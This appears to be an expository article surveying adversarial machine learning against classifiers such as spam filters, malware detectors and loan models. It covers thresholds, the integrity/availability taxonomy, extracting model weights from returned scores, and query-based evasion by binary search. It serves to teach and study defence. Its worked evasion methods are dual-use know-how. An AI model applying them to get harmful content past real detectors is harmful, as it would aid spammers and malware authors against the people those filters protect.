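# How information about a classifier helps people game it, and how score thresholds shape false positive and false negative attacks

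## Scores, thresholds and the two errors an attacker can cause

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a few classes. Many everyday classifiers have only two classes. A spam filter sends a message to the inbox or the spam folder, a malware detector lets a program run or stops it, and a lender's model accepts or rejects an applicant. Some governments use similar rules to decide which families get a welfare benefit. Engineers usually fit such a rule to past examples instead of writing it by hand. The rule computes a number for each case, called the score, and compares it with a fixed value, called the threshold.

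People who gain or lose by a classifier's decision have a reason to tamper with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the guide to such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early demonstrations against the simple classifiers in spam filters to 2004. People often worry that classifiers become easier to game as outsiders learn more about them. This worry is reasonable but vague, because "knowing about" a classifier can mean anything from having read its error rate to holding a full copy of it, and an outsider may want either a false positive or a false negative.

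### From words to a score to a decision

A toy spam filter is enough to show the parts. It checks three features of a message: whether the word "free" appears, whether "winner" appears, and how many times "meeting" appears. It then adds up

z = −2 + 3 (if "free" appears) + 2 (if "winner" appears) − 1.5 × (number of times "meeting" appears).

Training sets the multipliers, which are called weights. A word that was common in past spam gets a positive weight, and a word that was common in ordinary office mail gets a negative one. The −2 is the total for a message with none of the three words. The total z is the log-odds of spam, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the message is spam to the probability that it is not. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability p, which is the score. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. The filter flags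 a message when p is at least 0.5, or equivalently when z is at least 0.

| Message | z | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with "free" and "winner" | 3 | 0.95 | flag |
| The same spam with one "meeting" | 1.5 | 0.82 | flag |
| The same spam with two | 0 | 0.50 | flag |
| The same spam with three | −1.5 | 0.18 | pass |
| A firm's harmless newsletter | −2 | 0.12 | pass |
| The same newsletter with "free" slipped in | 1 | 0.73 | flag |

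Each "meeting" the spammer adds lowers the log-odds by 1.5, but only the third changes the decision. The decision boundary is the set of messages whose score equals the threshold. Adding one word can change the decision only if the message is already close to this boundary.

In the last two rows, the attacker is instead a competitor of the firm. The competitor gets the word "free" into the firm's newsletter, for example by paying for a small notice in it. The filter now blocks the newsletter, even though it is as harmless as before.

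### What moving the threshold does

The filter's owner cannot eliminate errors by choosing a threshold. A notice of a free concert and an advertisement for free pills may both contain "free" and neither of the other two words. Both then score 0.73, so any threshold either flags both or passes both. At 0.5, the filter flags both, and the concert notice is a false positive, a harmless input that the classifier flags. At 0.9, it passes both, and the pill advertisement is a false negative, a harmful input that the classifier passes. Real filters use far more features and separate the two kinds of mail much better. But as long as some harmful and harmless messages get similar scores, raising the threshold lets more harmful ones through, and lowering it blocks more harmless ones.

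The threshold also determines how much work each attacker has to do. At 0.9, the spammer needs only one "meeting" instead of three. The competitor's job gets harder, because "free" alone leaves the newsletter at 0.73, and it takes both "free" and "winner" to get it blocked. Moving the threshold to make one attack harder makes the other easier.

Engineers draw the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags (the true positive rate) against the share of harmless cases that it flags (the false positive rate). The curve typically rises steeply at first and then flattens, so catching each additional harmful case causes more false alarms than catching the one before. Bursztein (2018) illustrates this with invented numbers in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*.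 Cutting false negatives from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise false positives from 0.3% to 0.42%, while the next cut of the same size, to 0.1%, might raise them to 2%, an increase about thirteen times as large.

Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. Bursztein, one of the people behind Gmail's defences, reports that Gmail put 0.05% of good mail in the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam into the inbox. These are Google's own figures from 2018, and his post does not explain how the company measured them. Gmail leans towards letting spam through because users mind losing an important letter more than deleting the odd piece of spam. For account recovery, where someone who has lost a password tries to prove that the account is theirs, Bursztein recommends that the classifier refuse when in doubt, because letting a hacker in is much worse than turning away the rightful owner.

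Those two examples use "false positive" differently. In the passage on account recovery, it means a hacker who gets in, because "positive" means "this is the owner". In the passage on Gmail, it means a good email that gets blocked, because "positive" means "this is spam". Each use makes sense by itself, but the two are easy to confuse because the attacker wants a false positive in the first case and a false negative in the second.

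Security researchers usually avoid confusion by using "positive" to mean flagged, whatever the system is for. Under this convention, a hacker who recovers someone else's account is a false negative. For loans and benefits, "wrongly approved" and "wrongly refused" are clearer terms, because applicants take a positive answer to mean yes. A wrongly approved applicant is a false negative, because the rule should have flagged them but didn't. A wrongly refused applicant is a false positive, because the rule flagged them without good reason. The convention works whether a high score is good or bad, since a lender flags applicants who score below its threshold and a spam filter flags messages that score above its threshold.

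### The two errors as an attacker's aims

The usual names for the two aims, integrity attack and availability attack, come from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). Its running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. An integrity attack causes false negatives by getting intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Barreno and colleagues point out that an administrator may respond by switching the detector off. Flooding a detector with false alarms can therefore be an indirect way to get real intrusions past it.

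*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which gives the longer version of the scheme, ties availability more closely to false positives. In its examples, a virus author wants a false negative so that the virus gets through, while an unscrupulous merchant wants false positives so that the detector mistakes a competing web store's customers for intruders and blocks them. This second definition suits the toy newsletter better than the first, because blocking one newsletter leaves the filter usable for everybody except the firm that sent it.

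Both papers also separate attacks by what the attacker touches. In a causative attack he corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. In an exploratory attack he leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes that the finished classifier already makes, often by probing it, that is, by submitting inputs and watching the response. Since either method can serve either aim, there are four combinations, and Barreno and colleagues illustrate each in their 2010 paper with a story about a spam filter:

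- A spammer plans an advertisement and first sends innocent messages made of the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts single words learns that they are harmless, and the advertisement later gets through (causative, integrity).
- An attacker sends spam stuffed with everyday words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking ordinary mail (causative, availability). The researchers tried this one on a real filter, SpamBayes.
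- A spammer swaps tell-tale words for less common synonyms until the filter stops recognising the message (exploratory, integrity).
- A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and bounced messages, holiday replies and angry complaints bury the victim's inbox (exploratory, availability).

The last story is an odd fit because the victim loses the use of his mail even though the filter has made no mistake, since the replies really are not spam. Barreno and colleagues concede in the same paper that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component were not common. They suspect that somebody who wants to disrupt a service and cannot touch the training data has easier ways to do it. They do sketch one attack that works through the classifier's decision, in which an attacker forges break-in attempts that seem to come from an innocent computer and the system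 blocks that computer. The competitor who plants "free" in a newsletter is doing much the same thing. Both attackers have to get their material into something that carries somebody else's name, a real obstacle that a spammer doesn't face because he only has to edit his own message.

A third distinction, independent of the other two, is whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate. A targeted attack aims to get one particular input misclassified, such as a specific newsletter or virus, while an indiscriminate attack can use any error of the kind the attacker wants. An indiscriminate spammer has the easier task because he can try many messages and keep whichever one passes.

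The NIST guide gives some of the older papers' terms different meanings. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks on training "poisoning", which means nearly the same as "causative". They define an integrity violation as forcing the system to give the predictions the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown as stopping other people from getting timely and reliable access to the service. Neither definition mentions false positives or false negatives. The planted "free" is therefore an integrity violation under the guide's definitions, because it produces the flag the attacker wanted, but an availability attack in the Berkeley scheme. The guide's example of an availability attack on a finished predictive model whose training the attacker cannot reach is the energy-latency attack, which feeds the model inputs that take a lot of time and energy to process.

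The meaning of "evasion" has widened in a similar way. The guide uses it for any change to an input that makes the classifier assign it to a class the attacker chose. In the narrower everyday sense, evasion means altering something harmful so that the classifier misses it, which is one way to cause a false negative.

### How much the attacker can see

Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker who has worked out a classifier's boundary can cause either kind of error, by picking intrusions that the system will miss or by altering harmless inputs until the system flags them. They listed the importance of keeping such information secret as an open problem, and asked whether full knowledge makes every exploratory attack trivial.

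Attackers can have different degrees of access to a classifier. With white-box access, an attacker knows the features, the parameters and the threshold. With score access, he can submit inputs, called queries, and read their scores, but he cannot see the parameters. With label-only access, each query returns only the final decision. An attacker may also have no access at all.

| Access | Nearest term in the NIST guide | The spammer facing the toy filter |
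|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box, which also includes the training data | Works out on paper that three uses of "meeting" are enough |
| Score | Black-box, score-based | Adds one "meeting", watches 0.95 fall to 0.82, and carries on |
| Label-only | Black-box, decision-based | Adds one, then two, sees no change, and may give up one word too early |
| None | Black-box | Guesses, or practises on a filter of his own |

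The first two additions of "meeting" bring the attacker closer to success, but only an attacker with score access can see that. An attacker with label-only access learns only "flagged" or "passed", so both additions look like failures.

A score can reveal still more. Suppose the attacker knows that the filter is a logistic regression on those three words. He sends it an empty message and three messages with one of the words each, and gets back scores of 0.12, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.03. He converts the scores to log-odds and subtracts the empty message's value from each of the others, which gives him the weight of every word, up to rounding error. He can only narrow down the threshold. If he also sees that the filter flagged the message at 0.50 and passed the one at 0.12, he knows the threshold is above 0.12 and no higher than 0.50.

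In 2006, Barreno and colleagues argued that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary a classifier uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. As is usual in security engineering, they assume the algorithm is common knowledge.

Vassilev and colleagues place a "gray-box" range between full knowledge and almost none. A spammer who knew the three words but not their weights would fall in this range. The levels also overlap. An attacker can use queries, or public data of the same kind, to build a surrogate model, an approximation of the target that he can study offline with complete knowledge of its internals. He hopes that whatever fools the surrogate will also fool the target. The guide lists stealing a model's details as a separate attack, under privacy.

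Queries usually carry some risk for the attacker, because each one gives the defender an input to examine. Barreno and colleagues speculated in 2006 that a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary could reveal systematic probing, but they had not tested this. An attacker who knows where the boundary is may still be unable to cross it. Anyone can type "meeting" three times, but a virus writer has to change the file and keep the program working, and a spammer who disguises a sales pitch too thoroughly may not sell anything.

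### Gaming and honest improvement

Gaming means changing what the classifier measures to win an undeserved decision, without changing the quality that the classifier is supposed to measure. The spam with three uses of "meeting" is a clear case, because it still advertises what it did before. A loan applicant who shifts his credit card balance to a relative for the week of the application is also gaming, because he has changed the figure the lender sees but not his ability to repay. If he pays the balance off and keeps it paid off, he has probably become a safer borrower, which is honest improvement even if he did it only for the score.

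The word "undeserved" in this definition excludes people who only correct a filter's mistake. The organiser of the free concert may learn that "free" carries a weight of 3 and write "no charge" instead. Like a spammer, she has changed only the wording, but her message belongs in the inbox, so she has corrected a false positive. Knowing the weight helps her and the spammer equally, which is one reason lawyers disagree about when the risk of gaming justifies keeping a rule secret.

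It can be hard to tell gaming from real improvement, because the difference depends on whether changing a feature also changes the outcome being predicted. If people with long credit histories default less often, an applicant who keeps an old account open might become less likely to default or might only appear so, and the classifier's weights are not enough to tell which.

### The attacker has false positives too

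So far only the defender has been sorting cases. But many attackers have to choose their victims, and choosing victims is also classification. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a paper from Microsoft Research, works this out for attacks that cost something per target. In his model a fraction d of N people are viable, meaning that an attack on one of them brings a net gain G. An attack on anyone else wastes a cost C. The attacker cannot observe who is viable, so he gives each person a score from whatever he can observe and attacks those above a threshold. If he attacks a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, his expected profit is

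N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C].

The second term is the attacker's loss from false positives. Attacking everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Spammers have no reason to be selective because each additional message costs them almost nothing.

Other attackers have to pick a point on an ROC curve, and the best point moves sharply as viable victims become rare. Herley considers an attacker who, given one viable and one non-viable person at random, ranks them correctly 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a successful attack as he loses on a failed one. If 10% of people are viable, he profits most by attacking 24.6% of the population, and 8.18% of the population become victims. If 1% are viable, he should attack only 1.63%, and 0.34% become victims. A tenfold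 drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold. At 1%, most of the people who would have fallen for the attack never receive it, because reaching them would also mean paying for too many failed attacks.

This is how Herley explains the scam email in his title. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long correspondence, which is wasted on people who play along for a while and then back out. A story about millions stuck in Nigeria puts off nearly everyone who has heard of the scam or looks it up, and those who answer anyway are the most likely to pay. The email is the scammer's classifier, and its absurdity reduces his false positives. On a website that collects such emails, Herley found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country.

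That count is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. Imitation among scammers would produce the same pattern, and the paper has no data on what they spend or earn. The arithmetic is better supported than the explanation of motives, but it also assumes the attacker knows how common his victims are. A real attacker has to find this out by trial and error, and the rarer victims are, the fewer examples he has to learn from. He can also run out of money before he finds one. With a gain of 1,000 times the cost, even the best strategy leaves a 36.8% chance of finding nobody in the first 1,000 attacks, which at $20 each would leave him $20,000 down.

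Herley concludes that one defence is to give the attacker more false positives. Scam-baiters already do this by hand when they answer scam emails to waste the sender's time. These decoys lower the share of real victims among the people who look promising. In one version of the model, with a gain of 20 times the cost, a tenfold drop in that share cuts the number of victims by a factor of 45 if it starts at one in 100, and by a factor of 3,500 if it starts at one in 100,000.

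## Why knowledge helps against a classifier that does not change: the mathematical argument

An attacker who learns something true about a classifier can always ignore it. If the classifier does not change, every attack he could have tried before is still available and just as likely to succeed, so learning more cannot lower his best attainable chance of success. It is harder to determine how much a given piece of knowledge helps, and how easily an attacker who lacks it could get it by experiment.

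### The freedom to ignore information

To write the argument down, let f be the classifier, which the attacker does not fully know, and let a be the input he finally submits. Let u(a, f) be 1 if that input gets the decision he wants and 0 if it doesn't. With nothing more to go on, he picks the input with the highest average success over all the classifiers he thinks possible:

V₀ = max over a of E[u(a, f)].

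If he first sees a signal s, such as a leaked weight or the response to a query, he can choose a different input for each value of s:

V₁ = E[max over a of E[u(a, f) | s]].

V₁ is at least as large as V₀, because an attacker who sees the signal can ignore it and submit the input they would have chosen without it. The argument covers both false negatives and false positives, since u can stand for a harmful input that passes or a harmless one that the classifier flags.

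This is the simplest case of a statistical result in Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, which compares sources of information by how useful they are to someone making a decision. Source A is at least as good as source B for every decision and every set of payoffs exactly when someone with A can imitate B by discarding detail or adding random noise. For the attacker above, B is no information at all, which anyone can imitate by ignoring what they know.

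The same test ranks most levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model and can compute any score or label himself, so he is at least as well off as an attacker with any other level of access. An attacker who sees both the score and the decision can ignore the score, so he is at least as well off as one with label-only access. Access to scores without decisions does not fit into this ranking, because a spammer who sees his score fall from 0.95 to 0.50, but never learns which messages arrive or where the threshold lies, does not know when to stop changing his message.

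A small example gives the size of the effect. A spammer has ten candidate changes to a message. He knows that exactly one of them will get it past the filter, but not which, and he can make one real attempt. If he guesses blindly, he succeeds 10% of the time. Now suppose he can first send three free probes to an account of his own behind the same filter. There is a 30% chance that one of them hits on the change that works. In the other 70% of cases he guesses among the seven that remain and is right one time in seven, which adds 10%. His total is 40%. With n candidates and q free probes, where q is less than n, the chance is

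q/n + (n − q)/n × 1/(n − q) = (q + 1)/n.

Nine probes bring it to 100%, because nine failures identify the tenth change.

The argument holds only if the information is true or the attacker knows how reliable it is. An attacker who believes a false tip that the fourth change works will fail every time, which is worse than guessing. But if he knows that tips from this source are right only 5% of the time, he can avoid the fourth change, pick one of the other nine and succeed 10.6% of the time, slightly more often than by guessing.

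The proof also assumes that the attacker can use the information without expense or risk. Probes that cost money or put his account at risk may not be worth sending, although he is still free not to send them. Most importantly, the filter must stay the same between the time he studies it and the time he attacks it. If the owner changes it in response to the disclosure or the probes, the attacker's options no longer have the same chances of success, and the proof fails.

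When all these conditions hold, knowledge cannot lower an attacker's average success, but it may not raise it either. For example, a spammer gains nothing from knowing the weight of a word they can neither add nor remove. Knowledge can also hurt in individual cases, because the guarantee covers only the average. A spammer who correctly learns that most filters favour office vocabulary will do worse than before against the rare filter that doesn't.

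### What scores give away

Scores are worth so much to an attacker because they turn his problem into school algebra. In a logistic regression with d features, a score p satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where b is the baseline and the w's are the weights. The attacker knows the x's because he wrote the message, and he knows p because the filter returned it. Each query therefore gives him one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. If the scores are exact and no equation follows from the others, d + 1 queries recover the whole model, and fewer do not. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call this an equation-solving attack. They point out that the attacker can write all his queries in advance and send them in one batch, and that the number he needs does not depend on how much data the owner used for training.

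The toy spam filter has three features, which is why four queries, the empty message and one message for each word, were enough to reveal its weights. Written out, the equations are

- b = log(0.119/0.881) = −2.00 from the empty message,
- b + w(free) = log(0.731/0.269) = 1.00,
- b + w(winner) = log(0.500/0.500) = 0,
- b + w(meeting) = log(0.029/0.971) = −3.51.

Subtracting the first line from each of the others leaves weights of 3.00, 2.00 and −1.51. The true values are 3, 2 and −1.5, and the small error comes from rounding the scores to three decimals. Coarser rounding does more damage, but not evenly:

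| Scores rounded to | Baseline | "free" | "winner" | "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | −2 | 3 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Three decimals | −2.002 | 3.002 | 2.002 | −1.509 |
| Two decimals | −1.992 | 2.987 | 1.992 | −1.484 |
| One decimal | −2.197 | 3.045 | 2.197 | no finite value |

If scores are rounded to one decimal, the score of the "meeting" message becomes 0.0, whose log-odds are minus infinity. Rounding distorts the log-odds most near 0 and 1, where a small change in the probability is a large change in the log-odds. An error of 0.005 moves the log-odds by 0.02 if the score is 0.5, but by 0.17 if it is 0.03. A spammer who knows this uses test messages that score near the middle of the range. He sends "free" and "meeting" together, gets a score of 0.4, and compares it with the 0.7 for "free" alone. This gives him a weight of −1.25 for "meeting", which is a poor estimate but good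 enough for him to see which word to add.

Small errors in the weights matter only for messages that lie almost on the boundary. The spam with "free", "winner" and two uses of "meeting" has true log-odds of exactly 0, so it lies on the boundary, and the filter flags it. Using the three-decimal weights, the spammer calculates −0.02 and wrongly expects the message to pass. Using the two-decimal weights, he calculates +0.02 and correctly adds a third "meeting". He could have avoided the mistake by adding one more word than his calculation required. In tests on larger models of the same family, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and that an attacker still did far better with two decimals than with labels alone.

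What an attacker can learn from a score depends on the kind of model. A neural network's scores also give equations in its parameters, but the equations are not linear, and solving them may yield only a close copy of the model. Decision trees give no such equations. A tree sorts inputs by a series of questions and gives the same score to every input that ends on the same branch, so the attacker can use the score to identify the branch. He changes one feature at a time, and when the score jumps, he knows the input has crossed one of the tree's dividing lines. Rounding is a better defence here because it gives different branches the same score. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely weaken this attack on most of the classification trees they tested.

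### What labels leave open

Suppose the toy filter answers the same four queries with labels only. The empty message passes, "free" and "winner" each get flagged, and "meeting" passes. With the threshold at log-odds of 0, the spammer learns four inequalities:

b < 0, b + w(free) ≥ 0, b + w(winner) ≥ 0, b + w(meeting) < 0.

The true filter satisfies them. So does every filter with the same baseline, the same weights for "free" and "winner", and any weight below 2 for "meeting". In some of these infinitely many filters, adding "meeting" can get a spam message through, and in others it raises the message's spam score, so the spammer doesn't know whether to add the word or avoid it.

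Each label has two possible values, so four labels can come back in at most 16 different patterns, and an attacker can use them to distinguish at most 16 filters. A single score rounded to three decimals has 1,001 possible values, so it can distinguish up to 1,001 filters. Some facts stay hidden however many labels the attacker collects. For example, if the owner doubled the baseline and all three weights, most of the scores would change but every label would stay the same. This doesn't hurt the attacker, because the decisions depend only on the ratios between those numbers.

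He can still learn a great deal by choosing each query based on the last answer. For example, a malware author's program might be flagged as it is but pass with 1,024 kilobytes of harmless padding. He tries 512 kilobytes. If the detector flags that version, the boundary lies between 512 and 1,024, and if it passes, between 0 and 512. Either way, one query halves the range. After ten queries he knows the padding he needs to within a kilobyte, and after twenty, to within a byte. Shrinking a gap of G to at most η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up, and by the counting limit, no other method can guarantee to do it in fewer.

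This is binary search. Between any flagged input and any passed input, it always finds a point where the decision changes, provided that the attacker can produce the inputs in between. If the boundary crosses the line between the two inputs several times, the search finds only one of the crossings, which may not be the most useful one.

For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, repeated binary searches recover the weights too. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, give the procedure for features that can take any value:

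1. Start from a flagged input and change its features one at a time to match an input that passes. At some point the label flips, and the feature changed last must have a weight other than zero.
2. Use binary search on that feature to get very close to the boundary, then move it one unit away on the passing side.
3. For every other feature, search for the distance it has to move to flip the label. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.

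If the toy filter's features could take any value, an input that needed one more unit of "free" to reach the boundary would have log-odds of −3. It would also reach the boundary if "winner" rose by 1.5 or "meeting" fell by 2. From these distances, the attacker can correctly conclude, without ever seeing a score, that "winner" has two thirds of the weight of "free" and that "meeting" has half of it with the opposite sign.

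### The cheapest disguise

Most attackers do not need a copy of the classifier. Every change to a sales pitch makes it sell a little less, so a spammer looks for the change that gets his message through and weakens the pitch the least.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) solved this problem in *Adversarial Classification*, treating spam filtering as a game where each side knows all the other's costs and the attacker also knows the filter's parameters. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up word weights much as the toy filter does, but estimates each weight separately from word counts. The attacker calculates how far a message's log-odds lie above the threshold, finds the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the gap, and sends the altered message if the changes cost less than he gains.

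Even for an attacker with full knowledge, finding the exact optimum is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which requires choosing among items of different weight and value. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rounding the log-odds to whole steps, which makes the search fast and as precise as the attacker wants.

The test of the attack used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list for linguists. Without the attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed around the attacker's costs and the assumption that he would use this strategy, missed 93.

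The result is a ceiling on what an attacker could achieve against that filter with those 20 words. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that real opponents would rarely know each other's parameters, and left incomplete knowledge for later work. Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic and replaced it with queries. Their attacker starts with one flagged input, one input that passes, and an ideal input xᵃ, the message he would send if there were no filter. He also knows the features. The cost of a disguised version x is

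a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + a_n|x_n − x_nᵃ|,

where each aᵢ says how much it hurts him to change feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that passes. He succeeds if he finds a passing input that costs no more than k times this minimum, and if the number of queries he needs grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem and not exponentially. Lowd and Meek call the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

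With continuous features and a linear classifier, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes. The best disguise changes only the feature with the largest weight, ignoring sign, relative to its cost, because changing any other feature would cost more for the same effect on the score. If "free" has a weight of 3 and "meeting" has a weight of −1.5, and both cost the same per unit, he should change "free". If a unit of "meeting" costs only a third as much, he should change "meeting" instead. He estimates the weights by the three steps above, picks the feature, and runs one more binary search along it.

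Features that are only present or absent are harder for an attacker because they have no intermediate values to search. Lowd and Meek prove that it can be hard even to find out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 8, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter flags any total above 11. The fourth word matters because the words worth 3 and 8 add up to exactly 11, so adding it puts the total over the limit. If the limit were 12, no combination of the other three would be close enough to it for the fourth word to change the decision. Finding a combination that adds up to exactly the limit among thousands of words is the subset-sum problem, another for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

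Lowd and Meek prove that if every changed word is equally bad for the spammer, he can get his message past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from a legitimate message that passes and lists the words in which it differs from his ideal spam. He then restores the spam's wording one word at a time, keeping each restoration if the message still passes. He also tries replacing two of the remaining changes with one new change, and he stops when neither move works. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would do more to get the message through than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the swap would have succeeded.

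They tried a faster version of this method on two linear filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages sorted by their recipients. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which for two classes is the same thing as logistic regression. The spammer could add or remove words from a given list, and the table gives the medians over the runs in which he found a starting point:

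| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| The 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

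The typical disguise changed 11% to 17% more words than the smallest possible one, and the worst changed 50% more. An attacker with full knowledge would therefore have changed a tenth to a seventh fewer words and needed no queries. The shorter word lists cut the number of queries about tenfold or more. Knowing which words are common did not help, since a thousand random words worked just as well. The maximum entropy filter is also linear, but it was easier to fool because it put more of its weight on a few words.

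These figures somewhat overstate how well the attacker did. They leave out the runs (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy) in which swapping words between his two starting messages never flipped the label. Lowd and Meek expect that he could usually have avoided this by starting from a different pair. The filters also ran in a simulation, with nobody there to notice a quarter of a million test messages.

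### Beyond straight boundaries

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the analysis to a much larger family, classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. An intrusion detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic has a convex passed set. A rule that flags a payment only if it meets several linear conditions at once has a convex flagged set.

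Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker's cost is the sum of his changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. With D features, he picks a cost C and tests 2D inputs, each of which moves one feature up or down from his ideal input until the cost reaches C. If the classifier flags them all, it must also flag every other input with a cost of C or less, because each of those is a mixture of inputs already known to be flagged. The minimum cost of a disguise is then above C. If any test input passes, the minimum is C or less. He can therefore close in on the minimum by binary search on C. With 100 features, and a minimum that he initially knows only to lie in a range whose top is 1,024 times its bottom, he needs seven rounds to get within 10% of it, which takes at most 1,400 queries.

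The attacker reaches this point without learning most of the boundary. Mapping a general convex set from labels takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues prove that he doesn't need that many to find one input that passes and is close to what he originally wanted to send. A classifier can therefore be easy to evade even when it is practically impossible to copy.

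If the passed set is the convex one, testing single-feature changes is no longer enough, because the disguise that requires the least change may alter several features at once. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks through the passed set, and the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. Theorists count this as efficient because the exponent is fixed, but D⁵ is 100,000 for ten features and ten billion for a hundred, before any constant factors. Few real services would answer that many queries.

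The attacker's own costs can matter even more. Suppose the flagged set is convex, but he measures cost as straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One change of 10 units then costs 10, while ten changes of one unit each cost only about 3.2 together. A cheap disguise may now lie in any of an enormous number of mixed directions. To be sure of getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum against every classifier in this family, any method needs at least

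[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For ε = 0.1, that is about seven million with 20 features and about 10³⁷ with 100.

The second number should not reassure a defender much, because it applies to the most difficult classifier in the family and to an attacker who insists on coming within 10% of the minimum. With 100 features, an attacker who accepts a little over ten times the minimum can go back to testing 200 single-feature changes per round. Attackers also face obstacles that the analysis leaves out. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, gets correct answers, and can submit any combination of feature values, including those that no real email or program would produce.

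### What hiding the scores buys

For a logistic regression with 100 features, an attacker can compute the entire model from 101 exact scores. If the owner returns only labels, the attacker can use the search along single features. He can work out which way to move each feature from the passing input he already has, and this can halve the number of directions, so about 700 labels may be enough to find a disguise within 10% of the smallest change that passes. Hiding the scores then multiplies his queries by about seven. Copying the model from labels takes more queries than finding a disguise. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many labels as scores to recover models of this kind in their experiments.

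Removing the scores from a fixed classifier's output never makes the attacker's task easier, and may make it harder. How much harder depends on the shape of the boundary, whether the features vary continuously, and which changes count as easy for the attacker. For linear classifiers, which include many spam filters, the proofs show that removing the scores only delays an attacker who can keep sending queries, so stopping him requires some separate limit on the number he can send.

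## What a fixed threshold gives the attacker, and what randomising it changes

An attacker who has found the threshold knows exactly how far he can go. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) describes a simple case in which a program on a hijacked computer sends spam, and a detector raises an alarm when the computer sends more than a set number of emails. The attacker would earn almost nothing by sending only a few emails, so he sends as many as he can without triggering the alarm. The detector's owner could lower the limit, but at some point it would flag too many ordinary computers, so the limit settles there and the attacker keeps sending spam just under it.

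### The jump at the cut-off

Suppose an attack of strength *a* scores *a*, and earns the attacker *a* if the detector misses it. Strength could be emails per day or password guesses per second, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the detector flags every score of 0.6 or more, an attack of strength 0.59 earns 0.59 and one of strength 0.6 earns nothing, so the attacker does best with a strength just below 0.6.

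Applicants for loans face the same jump from the other side, because they need a score above the threshold. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) works out which applicants will raise their scores. In its credit example, acceptance is worth 1 and raising a score by d costs 100d², so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, getting in costs 0.25 for an applicant at 0.55 and 0.81 for an applicant at 0.51. It would cost 1.21 for an applicant at 0.49, so she doesn't try and the lender refuses her. Only applicants in a narrow band below the threshold raise their scores, which is why real scores can bunch up just above a threshold that people know about.

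In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) consider scores from 1 to 100, where everybody with at least 50 is qualified and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. With a cut-off of 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 would gain by raising their scores. Moving the cut-off to 52 stops them and gives perfect accuracy, but qualified people at 50 and 51 then have to raise their scores to get in. If the reward instead rises gradually with the score, gaming may not be worthwhile for anybody.

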